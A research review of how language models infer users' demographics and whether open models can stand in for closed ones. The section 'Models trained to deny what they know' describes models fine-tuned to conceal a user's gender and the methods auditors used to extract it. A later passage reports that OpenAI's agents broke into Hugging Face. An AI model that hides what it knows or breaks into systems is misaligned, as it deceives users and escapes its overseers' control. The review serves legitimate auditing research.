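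The most revealing conversations combine the two designs. For example, the user says she is Black, then talks about stereotypically Hispanic interests. At the end of these conversations, the probe on Gemma gave "Hispanic" 74% of the time and "Black" 24%. When asked indirectly, Gemma identified her as Hispanic less than 2% of the time. When asked directly, it correctly answered "Black" 72% of the time after neutral interests but only 18% after Hispanic ones, and it mostly didn't name another race instead. Researchers without access to the weights would therefore miss this shift if they counted only how often the model named the wrong group, but they could detect it by also counting how often it named the right one.

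Steering with the probes' weights gave mixed evidence that the probes had found something the models use. Pushing a model towards the user's stated group made that group the least surprising in more than 77% of conversations and increased mentions of it in the answers. Pushing towards "no information" often backfired, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. The "no information" class probably captured what a plain greeting looks like rather than the absence of an opinion about the user. At high strengths the answers shrank to just the group's name, so the directions may be partly about producing that word.

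### What happens on real conversations

These gaps come from conversations full of stereotypes. Neplenbroek and colleagues studied real PRISM conversations in 2026 and found that probes beat simple baselines only slightly. They also tried an outside measure, in which Kimi K2.6, a much more capable open model, read each conversation and picked a group for each attribute.

| Attribute | Kimi's F1 score | Always naming the largest group |
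|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of seven attributes. It answered "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often, and it declined to answer for about 7% of the conversations, mostly on controversial topics. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict for both Kimi and the probes. The two methods can't be compared much further, because the probes were used on two smaller models and the study averaged the F1 scores differently for each method. Still, Kimi's scores fit the explanation that the probes did badly because the conversations contained few demographic clues.

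### The expertise score

Fuentes and Mueller compared an internal expertise score with the reading level of the answers to the same prompts. They calculated the score like this:

E = (h · e) / ‖e‖

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of the user's message, and e is the difference between the average activations for expert and beginner statements. Dividing by ‖e‖, the length of e, makes the score depend on the direction of e but not on its length. If h were (10, 5) and e were (3, 4), which has length 5, the score would be (30 + 20)/5 = 10.

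The outside quantity is the reading level of the answer, on the assumption that a model will write more simply for someone it takes for a beginner:

L = ½ (0.39w + 11.8s − 15.59) + ½ (0.1579d + 0.0496w)

Here w is the number of words per sentence, s is the number of syllables per word, and d is the percentage of words outside a list that ten-year-olds know. An answer with 20 words per sentence, 1.5 syllables per word and 30% difficult words scores (9.91 + 5.73)/2 = 7.8. In a check on 64 articles, each rewritten for three levels of English learner, the average score rose from 8.8 to 10.0 to 10.7, so it distinguishes the levels, though over a narrow range.

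Each prompt combined a work question with a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The study used 100 questions for each of 20 occupations and collected five answers to each question, for a total of 10,000 answers per group. As expected, the expertise score was higher for adults than for children, and higher when the user's stated occupation matched the question. Adding e to the activations raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered the level.

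The paper contradicts itself on whether race and gender affect the expertise score. It is also inconsistent about reading level, which the text describes as largely unresponsive to race, while an appendix reports a small but consistent advantage for Asian users. Income is the clearest case. In most occupations, users who gave a high income got more complex answers than those who gave a low one, and this difference could be measured without access to the model's activations.

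A real gap between the two measures would not necessarily mean that the model is suppressing a bias. Fuentes and Mueller steered by adding five times e or subtracting up to ten times e, a shift several times larger than the difference between an average beginner's statement and an average expert's. If, for example, five steps of e raise the reading level by one grade, and saying "I'm a woman" lowers the score by a twentieth of a step, the reading level should fall by a hundredth of a grade, which would be lost in the variation between answers. To show that a model suppresses a bias, a researcher would have to calculate the change in reading level that the internal shift predicts and find that the actual change is smaller.

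The hiring experiment has a similar problem. These are the shares of the 111 résumés that each model accepted:

| Model | Expertise subtracted | No steering | Expertise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Subtracting the expertise direction made all three models hire fewer candidates. But in Llama without steering, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Steering strongly along a direction can therefore change a model's decisions even if the model wasn't relying on that direction before. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would help show how much of the drop in hiring is specific to expertise.

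Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals in this task differ between demographic groups while the hiring rates don't. But the appendix reports no significant differences in the internal scores either. For the smaller Gemma model, those scores range only from 34.9 to 35.1 across the four combinations of race and gender. The internal and outside measures therefore agree here, since neither shows a significant difference between groups.

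### Writing style and signed names

In the next comparison, a model's internals seem to explain why one kind of cue matters and another doesn't. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, collected 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. GPT-4 and three open models generally gave plainer, less formal replies to the first style.

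They then crossed the two styles with a signature, by telling the model to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. These are the average US school grades of the resulting job applications:

| Style of the request | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Features more common among women | 13.35 | 13.21 |
| Features more common among men | 13.72 | 13.73 |

Style made a difference of roughly half a grade or less, and the name made no significant difference on this or any other measure. Annotators rated the more hedged rewrites less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5), so some of the style effect may come from unrealistic prompts.

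For the internal measurement, Van Koevering and Field trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. The probes' accuracy was 98.8% for telling the two styles apart, but only 71.7% for telling whether the signed name was a man's or a woman's. Van Koevering and Field take this to mean that the model encodes names weakly and doesn't use them, which would fit the behavioural result.

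The 71.7% score reflects the probe more than the model. The names came from a short list, so a program that looked each one up would be right almost every time. A prompt may run to dozens of tokens, and averaging their activations dilutes the signal from the one or two that spell the name. A probe on the activations at the name would almost certainly do much better. The high score for style is no more informative, because one version of the rewritten emails contained nearly three times as many hedges as the other, so a word count could also tell them apart. The two halves of the comparison also appear to come from different models, since the paper reports results from GPT-4 unless it states otherwise.

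The paper describes the relation between style and gender in two ways. The abstract puts names and style in the same representational space, which would suggest that the model treats hedging as a sign that the writer is a woman. The results section calls names and style largely independent, because both are easiest to read at layer 5 but show little interaction. Being readable at the same layer isn't evidence that they share a direction, since a layer has 3,072 numbers and can represent both separately. A more direct test would be to train a probe on names and apply it to the two styles. If it classified hedged requests as women's, the model would at least represent hedging and women's names in a similar way.

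Steering gave another partial result. Adding the direction for the hedged style made Llama's own writing hesitant, with phrases like "I'm not sure", whereas hedged requests led to plainer, less formal letters. So the direction may represent the style of the text without being what lowers the grade level of the reply. The outside measurements still show that style matters more than a signature, but the steering result adds little support.

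### Models trained to deny what they know

In all these studies, nobody knows for certain what the model represents. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by training the knowledge into the model. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 9B on 500 personal questions, on topics like health and lifestyle, whose answers always assumed a user of one gender. The training text never stated the gender. They also trained the copies to deny knowing it, and mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

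After training, the copies of Gemma answered two-option questions that depended on the user's gender about as well as an ordinary Gemma that was explicitly given the gender. A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It received the reply to a prompt and the output of an outside or internal method, and had to guess whether the user was "male" or "female".

When the prompts asked about the secret directly, the copies mostly refused, which gave the auditor no information. The best outside methods instead gave the model the beginning of a text and let it write the rest, as either the assistant or the user. With these methods, the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. The results average over copies trained on female users and copies trained on male users, so a method that always produced the same gender would have scored 50%.

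The internal methods also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. One translated middle-layer activations into the words they made most likely, and another used sparse autoencoders. When Cywiński and colleagues applied them to the original Gemma, the auditor's guesses did not improve, so the signal came from the training. They think the internal methods did worse because a model can decline to discuss the user's gender without retrieving it, which leaves nothing in the activations to read. Completing a text that needs the gender forces the model to retrieve it.

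On ordinary questions about health or clothes, where the copies had to use the user's gender to answer well, the internal methods gave the auditor a clear advantage over the reply alone. What an internal measurement finds therefore depends on both the prompt and the tool. *Retrieval is Enough* reports the same pattern in a later comparison on this kind of gender test. Sparse autoencoders scored 58%, close to chance, when the prompts asked about the user directly. The paper's own method, which looks up stored activations similar to the ones under study, did best on general questions, while a decoder that answers questions about activations did best on direct ones.

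That decoder belongs to the same family as the one Transluce built for user attributes. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of varied tasks, such as describing a hidden instruction or predicting the words before a given point. It beat the earlier internal tools on all three kinds of secret that Cywiński and colleagues had designed, and equalled or beat the best outside method on two of them. Its results were sensitive to the training setup, and one version with a narrower training set reached 91% on the gender test at its best learning rate but only 65% at the next best. A researcher who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which version to believe. The decoder also often guesses wrongly and doesn't express uncertainty.

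These artificial models may mislead in several ways. The planted gender is the same for every user, so it resembles a fixed assumption stored in the weights, whereas Ruth's model would have to infer her age from a remark about her grandson and might do so only faintly. The secrecy came from one short round of training aimed mainly at refusing questions. A model that learned to avoid a topic over a long commercial training process might also avoid it when completing a text. Internal tools may also look too good on such models. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues hadn't mixed unrelated chat into the training data, and training on another of their secrets, a single hidden word, left such strong traces in the activations that internal methods were unrealistically effective.

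The auditor also had an easy task because it only had to identify the user's gender from two options. An outsider studying a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a completion will always contain some gender if its opening calls for one. She would need to run the same completion without the preceding conversation and see whether the answer changes. Some interfaces don't allow users to have the model continue a half-written user message, which Cywiński and colleagues describe as a non-standard form of access.

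### Which method misses what

| Outside method | What it misses | What it can wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Attributes the model declines to state, such as income in Gemma | A guess the model makes only because someone asked |
| Indirect questions, scored by keywords | Answers that suit a group without naming it, such as replies in Spanish | An assumption about the user, when the answer only follows the topic |
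| Least surprising group | Cues too weak to overtake the model's default | A race or gender for users who gave no cue |
| Completing a text | Words that training has strongly suppressed, such as the hidden word | A gender that the opening of the text forced the model to supply |
| Paired prompts | Attributes the model represents but doesn't use | An effect of gender, when the wording or tone caused it |

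An outsider can reduce the errors in the last column by first running every method on a neutral conversation. The errors in the middle column are harder to reduce because she can't see them. Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. For example, a model that refuses a direct question may still give advice, and weak keywords make the advice method less accurate but don't affect a measure based on probabilities.

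Internal tools also miss things that you can learn by asking the model a simple question. Karvonen and colleagues trained three open models on the biographies of 100 invented people, with details such as country of origin and favourite food. The models gave the right detail more than 80% of the time when asked open-ended questions. The decoder was right about 14% of the time when it read the activations for a message that contained only the person's name. The models had learned the facts, but they may have retrieved them only when a question called for them. The question format also mattered, since the same models were close to chance on yes-or-no questions.

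Similar failures occurred in the other studies. A probe found no trace of OLMo's response to stereotypically female interests, though OLMo's probabilities and, more weakly, its answers shifted. Averaging the activations hid the gender of a name that was plainly visible in the prompt. In each case the internal tool was applied in the wrong place or trained on the wrong text. Someone with only the probe's result would have had no reason to doubt it.

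Internal measurements can also exaggerate what is inside a model. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared how strongly models link psychological traits in their activations and in their answers. The internal estimates were generally higher (1.38 to 1.77, against 0.52 to 1.53 for answers), but a test on synthetic data showed that the method inflated them. After correction, models with stronger internal links also had stronger links in their answers, with a correlation of 0.88. This is encouraging for outside methods, but the study covers personality, not demographics, and doesn't show that the internal links cause the answers.

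An outside method's success on one model does not reliably predict its success on another. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used probes and outside tests on 11 open models to check whether each model could tell a test from ordinary use. The probes usually did better. The highest probe score, 0.873, came from a model with only a billion weights, whose answers were no better than chance at 50.8%. In the Gemma family, a model with 2 billion weights answered correctly 77% of the time, but one with 27 billion did so only 51% of the time. If the same holds for demographics, a method validated on a small open model could fail on a larger one from the same developer.

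## Using an open model as a stand-in for a closed one

Researchers often find a demographic representation in an open model and conclude that ChatGPT or Claude probably has one too. For gender, the argument is:

1. An open model represents its user's gender internally.
2. A closed model gives similar answers to the same prompts.
3. Models that give similar answers have similar internals.
4. So the closed model represents its user's gender too.

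The conclusion follows from the premises, but similar answers don't guarantee similar internals. Salary models A and B gave identical answers, but only A computed the user's gender. Researchers therefore need the weaker claim that similar answers make similar internals likely. How likely depends on which answers match and how much models tend to resemble each other in general.

### Sports, jobs and GPT-5

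Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) make an argument of this kind in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They trained probes for gender, race and class on four open models: the French Magistral 24B, the Chinese Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 1B from an American non-profit, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Their 2,500 training messages came from invented users who stated all three attributes and also mentioned someone whose attributes differed, such as a rich neighbour, so the probes had to distinguish the user from other people.

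The probes' average AUC was 0.999 for Qwen, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. These scores show little by themselves, because the messages state the attributes the probes predict. The same probes also worked on messages that stated no gender, race or class, which is more informative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 50 occupations from US labour statistics, wrote 25 messages for each in which the user mentions the job, and ranked the occupations by the gender probe's output. The ranking closely followed the share of women in each job, with rank correlations of 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. The class probe's output followed hourly wages less closely (0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen).

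This is good evidence that, in these open models, stating a gender and mentioning a typically male or female job move the activations along a shared direction. It doesn't show that the models inferred anything about the user, because Hai and Li's gender probes also separated male-dominated from female-dominated jobs in sentences that had no user.

The researchers couldn't probe GPT-5, so they compared its career advice with GPT-OSS's. They used 200 pairs of jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and asked five times which job would suit the user. In one condition, the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman". In the other, a system prompt imitating ChatGPT's memory included a line naming the user's sport. GPT-5 refused over 98% of the requests that stated a gender but answered when given only the sport.

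| Model and cue | After a male cue | After a female cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sport in the system prompt | 82.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-OSS, gender stated by the user | 68.1% | 61.8% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. According to the text, GPT-5's percentages are the share of answers that named the stereotypically male job, so the sport changed that share by 20 points. According to the figure's caption and the methods section, they are the share of answers that fitted the stereotype. On that reading, GPT-5 named the male job for only 37.5% of users with a female-associated sport, and the difference was 45 points. For GPT-OSS, the difference would be 6 points on the first reading and 30 on the second.

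The two models' rates match for female cues but differ by almost 15 points for male cues, where the intervals don't overlap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti nevertheless describe the rates as matching. The models were also given different cues, sports for GPT-5 and stated genders for GPT-OSS, so even identical rates wouldn't show that they respond alike to the same prompt. When both were given the same prompt, with the gender stated, GPT-5 refused and GPT-OSS answered.

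The sport could also affect GPT-5's advice without any gender variable. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) describe a more general effect in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When they asked GPT-4o to continue "He likes yellow. He works as a", it wrote "school bus driver". They compared 109 prompts with versions that left out the irrelevant detail, and measured how often including the detail made the answer more similar to it. With no effect, the rate would be 50%. For GPT-4o, it was between 70% and 85%, depending on how they measured similarity, and all 13 models they tested were well above 50%.

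Boxing might similarly lead to "security guard" because the two terms often appear in the same texts. Gonen and colleagues suspect that much of the gender bias in language models is a special case of this effect. A researcher could separate the explanations by comparing baseball with softball, a nearly identical game that people associate with women. If swapping one for the other changes GPT-5's career advice about as much as swapping boxing for volleyball does, gender becomes a more likely explanation.

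Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't show that the gender direction affects career advice in any model, including GPT-OSS. They steered the open models and changed their guesses about the user's first name, neighbourhood and parents' country of origin, but they didn't steer the models when asking for career advice.

### Hiring decisions with and without access to activations

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a much closer match between open and closed models. They asked models whether to interview candidates based on 111 real IT résumés, varying the names and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate, and with a plain prompt the models treated the groups almost equally.

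The bias appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include. With a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Wherever a bias appeared, in open or closed models, it favoured Black and female candidates. In the closed models, it persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

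In four open models, they could also test whether the bias depended on an internal representation. They found a race direction and a gender direction by comparing average activations between groups, then changed the activations at every layer and token:

h′ = h − (u · h − b) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If u is (1, 0) and the groups average 4 and 2 on the first number, b is 3, and activations of (4.5, 7) and (1, 7) both become (3, 7). The second number stays the same, but later layers can no longer use the first to tell the groups apart.

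This brought the bias down to under 1 point in most cases, and always below 2.5. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from separate artificial prompts with no such colleges. This is strong evidence that names and colleges influence the open models' decisions partly through a shared direction.

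Applying the same correction to GPT-4o or Claude requires access to their activations. The closed models became biased under the same conditions and in the same direction as the open ones, so they plausibly rely on a similar representation. But a model with separate rules for names and for colleges could produce this pattern too.

The internals of the open models didn't reliably predict their behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks looked for race and gender features in models that seemed unbiased on the plain prompt. Models with more of these features tended to become more biased when the prompt was realistic, but Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

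### Why different models might learn similar things

Developers train their models on much of the same text. In a sample of 10 billion tokens from OLMo's public training text, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the share of women among the people described as doing each job or sport. These shares correlated with the gender probe's readings at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. The readings from the other three models also followed the shares in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Even the French and Chinese models reproduced American stereotypes. GPT-5's training text is secret, but it almost certainly associates nursing with women.

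*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world. Researchers often test for this convergence with centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each of two models, they calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of texts, then compare the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that both sets have the same pattern.

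*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high for unrelated models. If each list of activations has d numbers and the test uses n texts, two sets of random noise score about d/(d + n). With 4,096 numbers and 800 texts, that is 0.84. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance score is usually lower, but it still rises with the size of the model. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance score by shuffling the texts. When they corrected for it, most of the convergence in measures like CKA disappeared.

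Only agreement about neighbours remained, meaning that texts with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in another. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this is much weaker than the convergence Huh and colleagues claim. Messages from nurses and midwives could be neighbours in every model even if the models don't all have a gender direction that works the same way.

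A more direct test is to take something from one model and use it in another:

- *One dictionary for several models.* *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four open models. Given the same text, any two of them shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, which wasn't part of the training. One of the shared features responds to words for nationalities.
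- *Word vectors.* *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took the direction that makes a text-only model more likely to write a certain word, rotated it, and added it to a model that describes images. This changed which object the second model named.
- *Steering vectors.* *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions, mostly with similar effects. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that set the language of the reply. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others.
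- *Probes.* Sadeghi and Becker moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three open models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although most of those comparisons were inconclusive under the rules the researchers had set in advance.

If demographic attributes behave like truthfulness and sentiment, a finding that a model's activations encode the user's gender is more likely to hold for another model than a finding about how the gender direction affects its answers. But all of these experiments used activations or weights from both models, so outsiders can't repeat them with a closed model. They show how similar models tend to be, and any particular closed model may be an exception.

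*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that similarity also depends on the models' design. In most of the models tested, the similarity seemed to reflect which words occur together in the training text more than a deeper shared understanding. This is less of a problem for studying stereotypes, which are largely associations of this kind. Such similarity gives less support to claims about what a model assumes about its user, since those assumptions may depend more on how the developer trained it to act as an assistant.

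### Same answer, different reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), at Meta, tested whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log odds of "yes" against "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log odds changed. If two models rely on the same sentences, the deletions should change their log odds in the same way.

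They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear fit to the other model's numbers explains. Across all pairs of models, the median was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the reactions to deleted sentences. Agreement on reactions fell to 0.17 when they deleted single words. Some of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement on answers fell to between 0.41 and 0.50, about the same as for reactions to deleted sentences.

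The same problem affects demographic tests. Two models may both recommend $70,000 to a data analyst because that is what the job pays, even if they treat gender differently. It is more useful to compare how much their answers change when a demographic cue changes. For Ruth, a researcher could delete "My grandson says" from her message and measure how much this shifts each model's odds of recommending a simple laptop.

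The study also found that Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time. A simple comparison of the words in the question and the passage identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and guessing would do so 29% of the time. On the other questions, Qwen's most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47% of the time. A researcher can therefore partly tell from the stand-in alone when to trust it, though Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help with this.

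Similar internals also don't guarantee that models reach their answers in the same way. The open models attended to much the same parts of the text (median r² of 0.90), but their attention barely predicted how deleting a sentence would affect the answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 open models on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of models had more similar activations when they gave different answers (a CKA of 0.95) than when they gave the same one (0.91). Similarity was 0.88 in the layers that process the question but only 0.27 in the layers that produce the answer. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.86, so the high scores should be interpreted with caution.

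Theoretical results support the same conclusion. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed simple networks mathematically in *Not all solutions are created equal* and found that networks with similar representations can compute different functions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two models' representations carry the same usable information about the input, they also match on any task derived from it. The stand-in argument relies on the reverse, which doesn't hold.

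### What separates a closed product from an open model

The strongest closed models are probably much larger than the open models in these studies, and developers train them more heavily to handle sensitive topics. That may be why small open models recommended much higher salaries when steered towards a higher social class, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the Aspen user and the double-shift user almost the same advice. The difference may also arise because steering can have a stronger effect than anything a user types.

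A closed product also includes more than a language model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden system prompts, filters, web search and stored information about the user among the things that can change the product's answers. GPT-5's refusals to give career advice "as a woman" could come from its training or from a separate filter. An outsider can't tell which, and refusals caused by a filter would not be evidence about the model's representations.

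Developers also change their models, sometimes without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of identifying prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. An open model that matches a closed one might therefore no longer match it a few months later. Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in the leading models of 2025, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences between names in the leading models of 2026. The two studies used different prompts, so newer training is only one possible explanation.

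Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models can't support research on internal mechanisms, and that even open weights are only sometimes enough. They accept evidence from closed models that a behaviour exists. By that standard, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti showed that a sport can change GPT-5's career advice, but the reason is still unknown.

### Choosing and testing a stand-in

Researchers need to measure how closely an open model's answers match the closed model's, even when both come from the same developer. Such pairs, like GPT-OSS and GPT-5 or Gemma and Gemini, seem a natural choice because they may share training text and methods. In the Meta study, however, GPT-4o's answers matched those of Llama 3.3 70B, from a rival company, slightly better (0.85) than those of GPT-4.1 (0.84). The smallest Qwen model matched every other model poorly, including the larger Qwens.

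An open stand-in should match the closed model on more than one kind of cue. In the test of four kinds of race cue, Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-5.2 almost exactly when users stated that they were Black, while OLMo 2 7B recognised only 65% of them. A researcher who tested only stated race would therefore choose Llama, even though it differed widely from GPT-5.2 on names. Hu and colleagues found that direct and indirect race cues involve only partly overlapping neurons in open models, so agreement on stated race is weak evidence of agreement on names or hobbies. The researcher should compare the models on many kinds of cue, and look at the changes the cues cause as well as the answers.

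The most convincing test is to predict the closed model's behaviour before observing it. A correct prediction is weak evidence, however, if it would probably have come true anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that GPT-5 has a gender direction like GPT-OSS's. She predicts that GPT-5 will name more male-typed jobs when a prompt mentions hockey than when it mentions softball. If the chance of this is 95% with such a direction and 80% without one, a correct prediction raises her estimate only to 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73%.

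She learns more from a prediction that only GPT-OSS's internals suggest. If the prediction has a 60% chance of being correct when GPT-5 has the direction and a 10% chance when it doesn't, a correct prediction raises her estimate that it does to 93%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data may contain such cases. They compared the probes with a survey in which 398 Americans rated items as more masculine or feminine. Among pairs of sports that the survey clearly separated, GPT-OSS's gender probe ordered 76% of them as the respondents did and reversed the rest. If GPT-5's career advice followed GPT-OSS on the pairs where the probe and the survey disagree, common stereotypes couldn't explain the match.

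She should make the same predictions from other open models, such as Qwen and Magistral. If all of them predict GPT-5's behaviour equally well, the match probably reflects what language models learn from shared text, and isn't evidence that GPT-OSS resembles GPT-5 more than the others do. A failed prediction is harder to interpret. GPT-5 might lack the representation, or further training might have stopped it from using the representation for career advice.

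## Having the developer or an embedded assessor look inside

OpenAI could find out whether GPT-5 has a gender direction like the one in GPT-OSS by training a probe on GPT-5's activations. Outsiders would learn the answer if the company published it, let independent assessors train the probe on its premises, or ran an outsider's analysis on its own servers and returned the results.

### What developers publish

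In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic experimented on the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model that it has since retired. Its researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder that found millions of features in the model. For this experiment, they chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, added each feature's direction to the activations at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured how the model's answers changed on two knowledge tests and on BBQ, the bias benchmark that *ImplicitBBQ* later rewrote.

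Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on the knowledge scores, which fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, steering some features changed the bias scores. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, but also increased the age bias score by 13%. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

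The labels were a poor guide to what the features did. An automated method had written each label from the texts that activate the feature, and those texts need not match the feature's effect on answers. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted the model's answers on immigration by about 22 points, while the feature for immigrants taking jobs shifted them by about 4. Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while turning up the gender bias feature. Without steering, the model offered versions with "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and commented on the history of nursing. At 12, it wrote about schoolteachers instead.

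This experiment, which no outsider could have run, shows that some directions inside a closed commercial model affect its scores on a bias test. But it concerns the model's associations, not what it assumes about a user. The features respond to subjects such as ageism, working mothers or Asian culture, presumably whoever is asking. Anthropic also didn't report the effect of random directions of the same size, a gap that Holmov and colleagues' work makes important. Steering didn't clearly beat ordinary prompting either. Telling the model to take a generally pro-choice or generally anti-abortion position moved its share of anti-abortion answers from 13% to 83%.

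Developers have since published research on their own models' internals, but little of it concerns demographics. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme and adds two numbers, and OpenAI's researchers found features in GPT-4o for the character the model itself takes on. There is very little published evidence on whether Claude or ChatGPT represents Ruth's age.

Even a published result would be hard to interpret if the developer chose which results to release. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an age direction affects a model's advice. A test detects the effect 90% of the time if it exists, and wrongly reports one 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the developer runs one test and publishes the result whatever it is, a finding of no effect lowers the chance to 10%. If the developer runs five independent tests and publishes only one that found no effect, the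 chance falls only to 29%, because at least one of the five would miss a real effect 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Readers can't adjust for this unless they know how many tests the developer ran.

### Assessors inside the company

An independent assessor could report how many tests there were and which ones the company refused. Such arrangements expanded quickly in late 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and bring in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access".

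Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving such access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators start with narrower access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

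The METR team could plausibly run a probe, though Anthropic's description doesn't mention activations. Two of the exclusions would hinder a demographic study. The team can't see customer data, so it couldn't test a probe on real conversations with Claude, where probes trained on artificial text tend to fail. Model architecture is also off limits, and training a probe at each layer would reveal the number of layers. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally share architectural details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

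OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Several assessors can use *checkpoints*, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it studies | What it can use | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Not listed |
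| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Not listed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, test results | Not listed |
| Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour that emerges during training | Model internals, through its own software | Yes |

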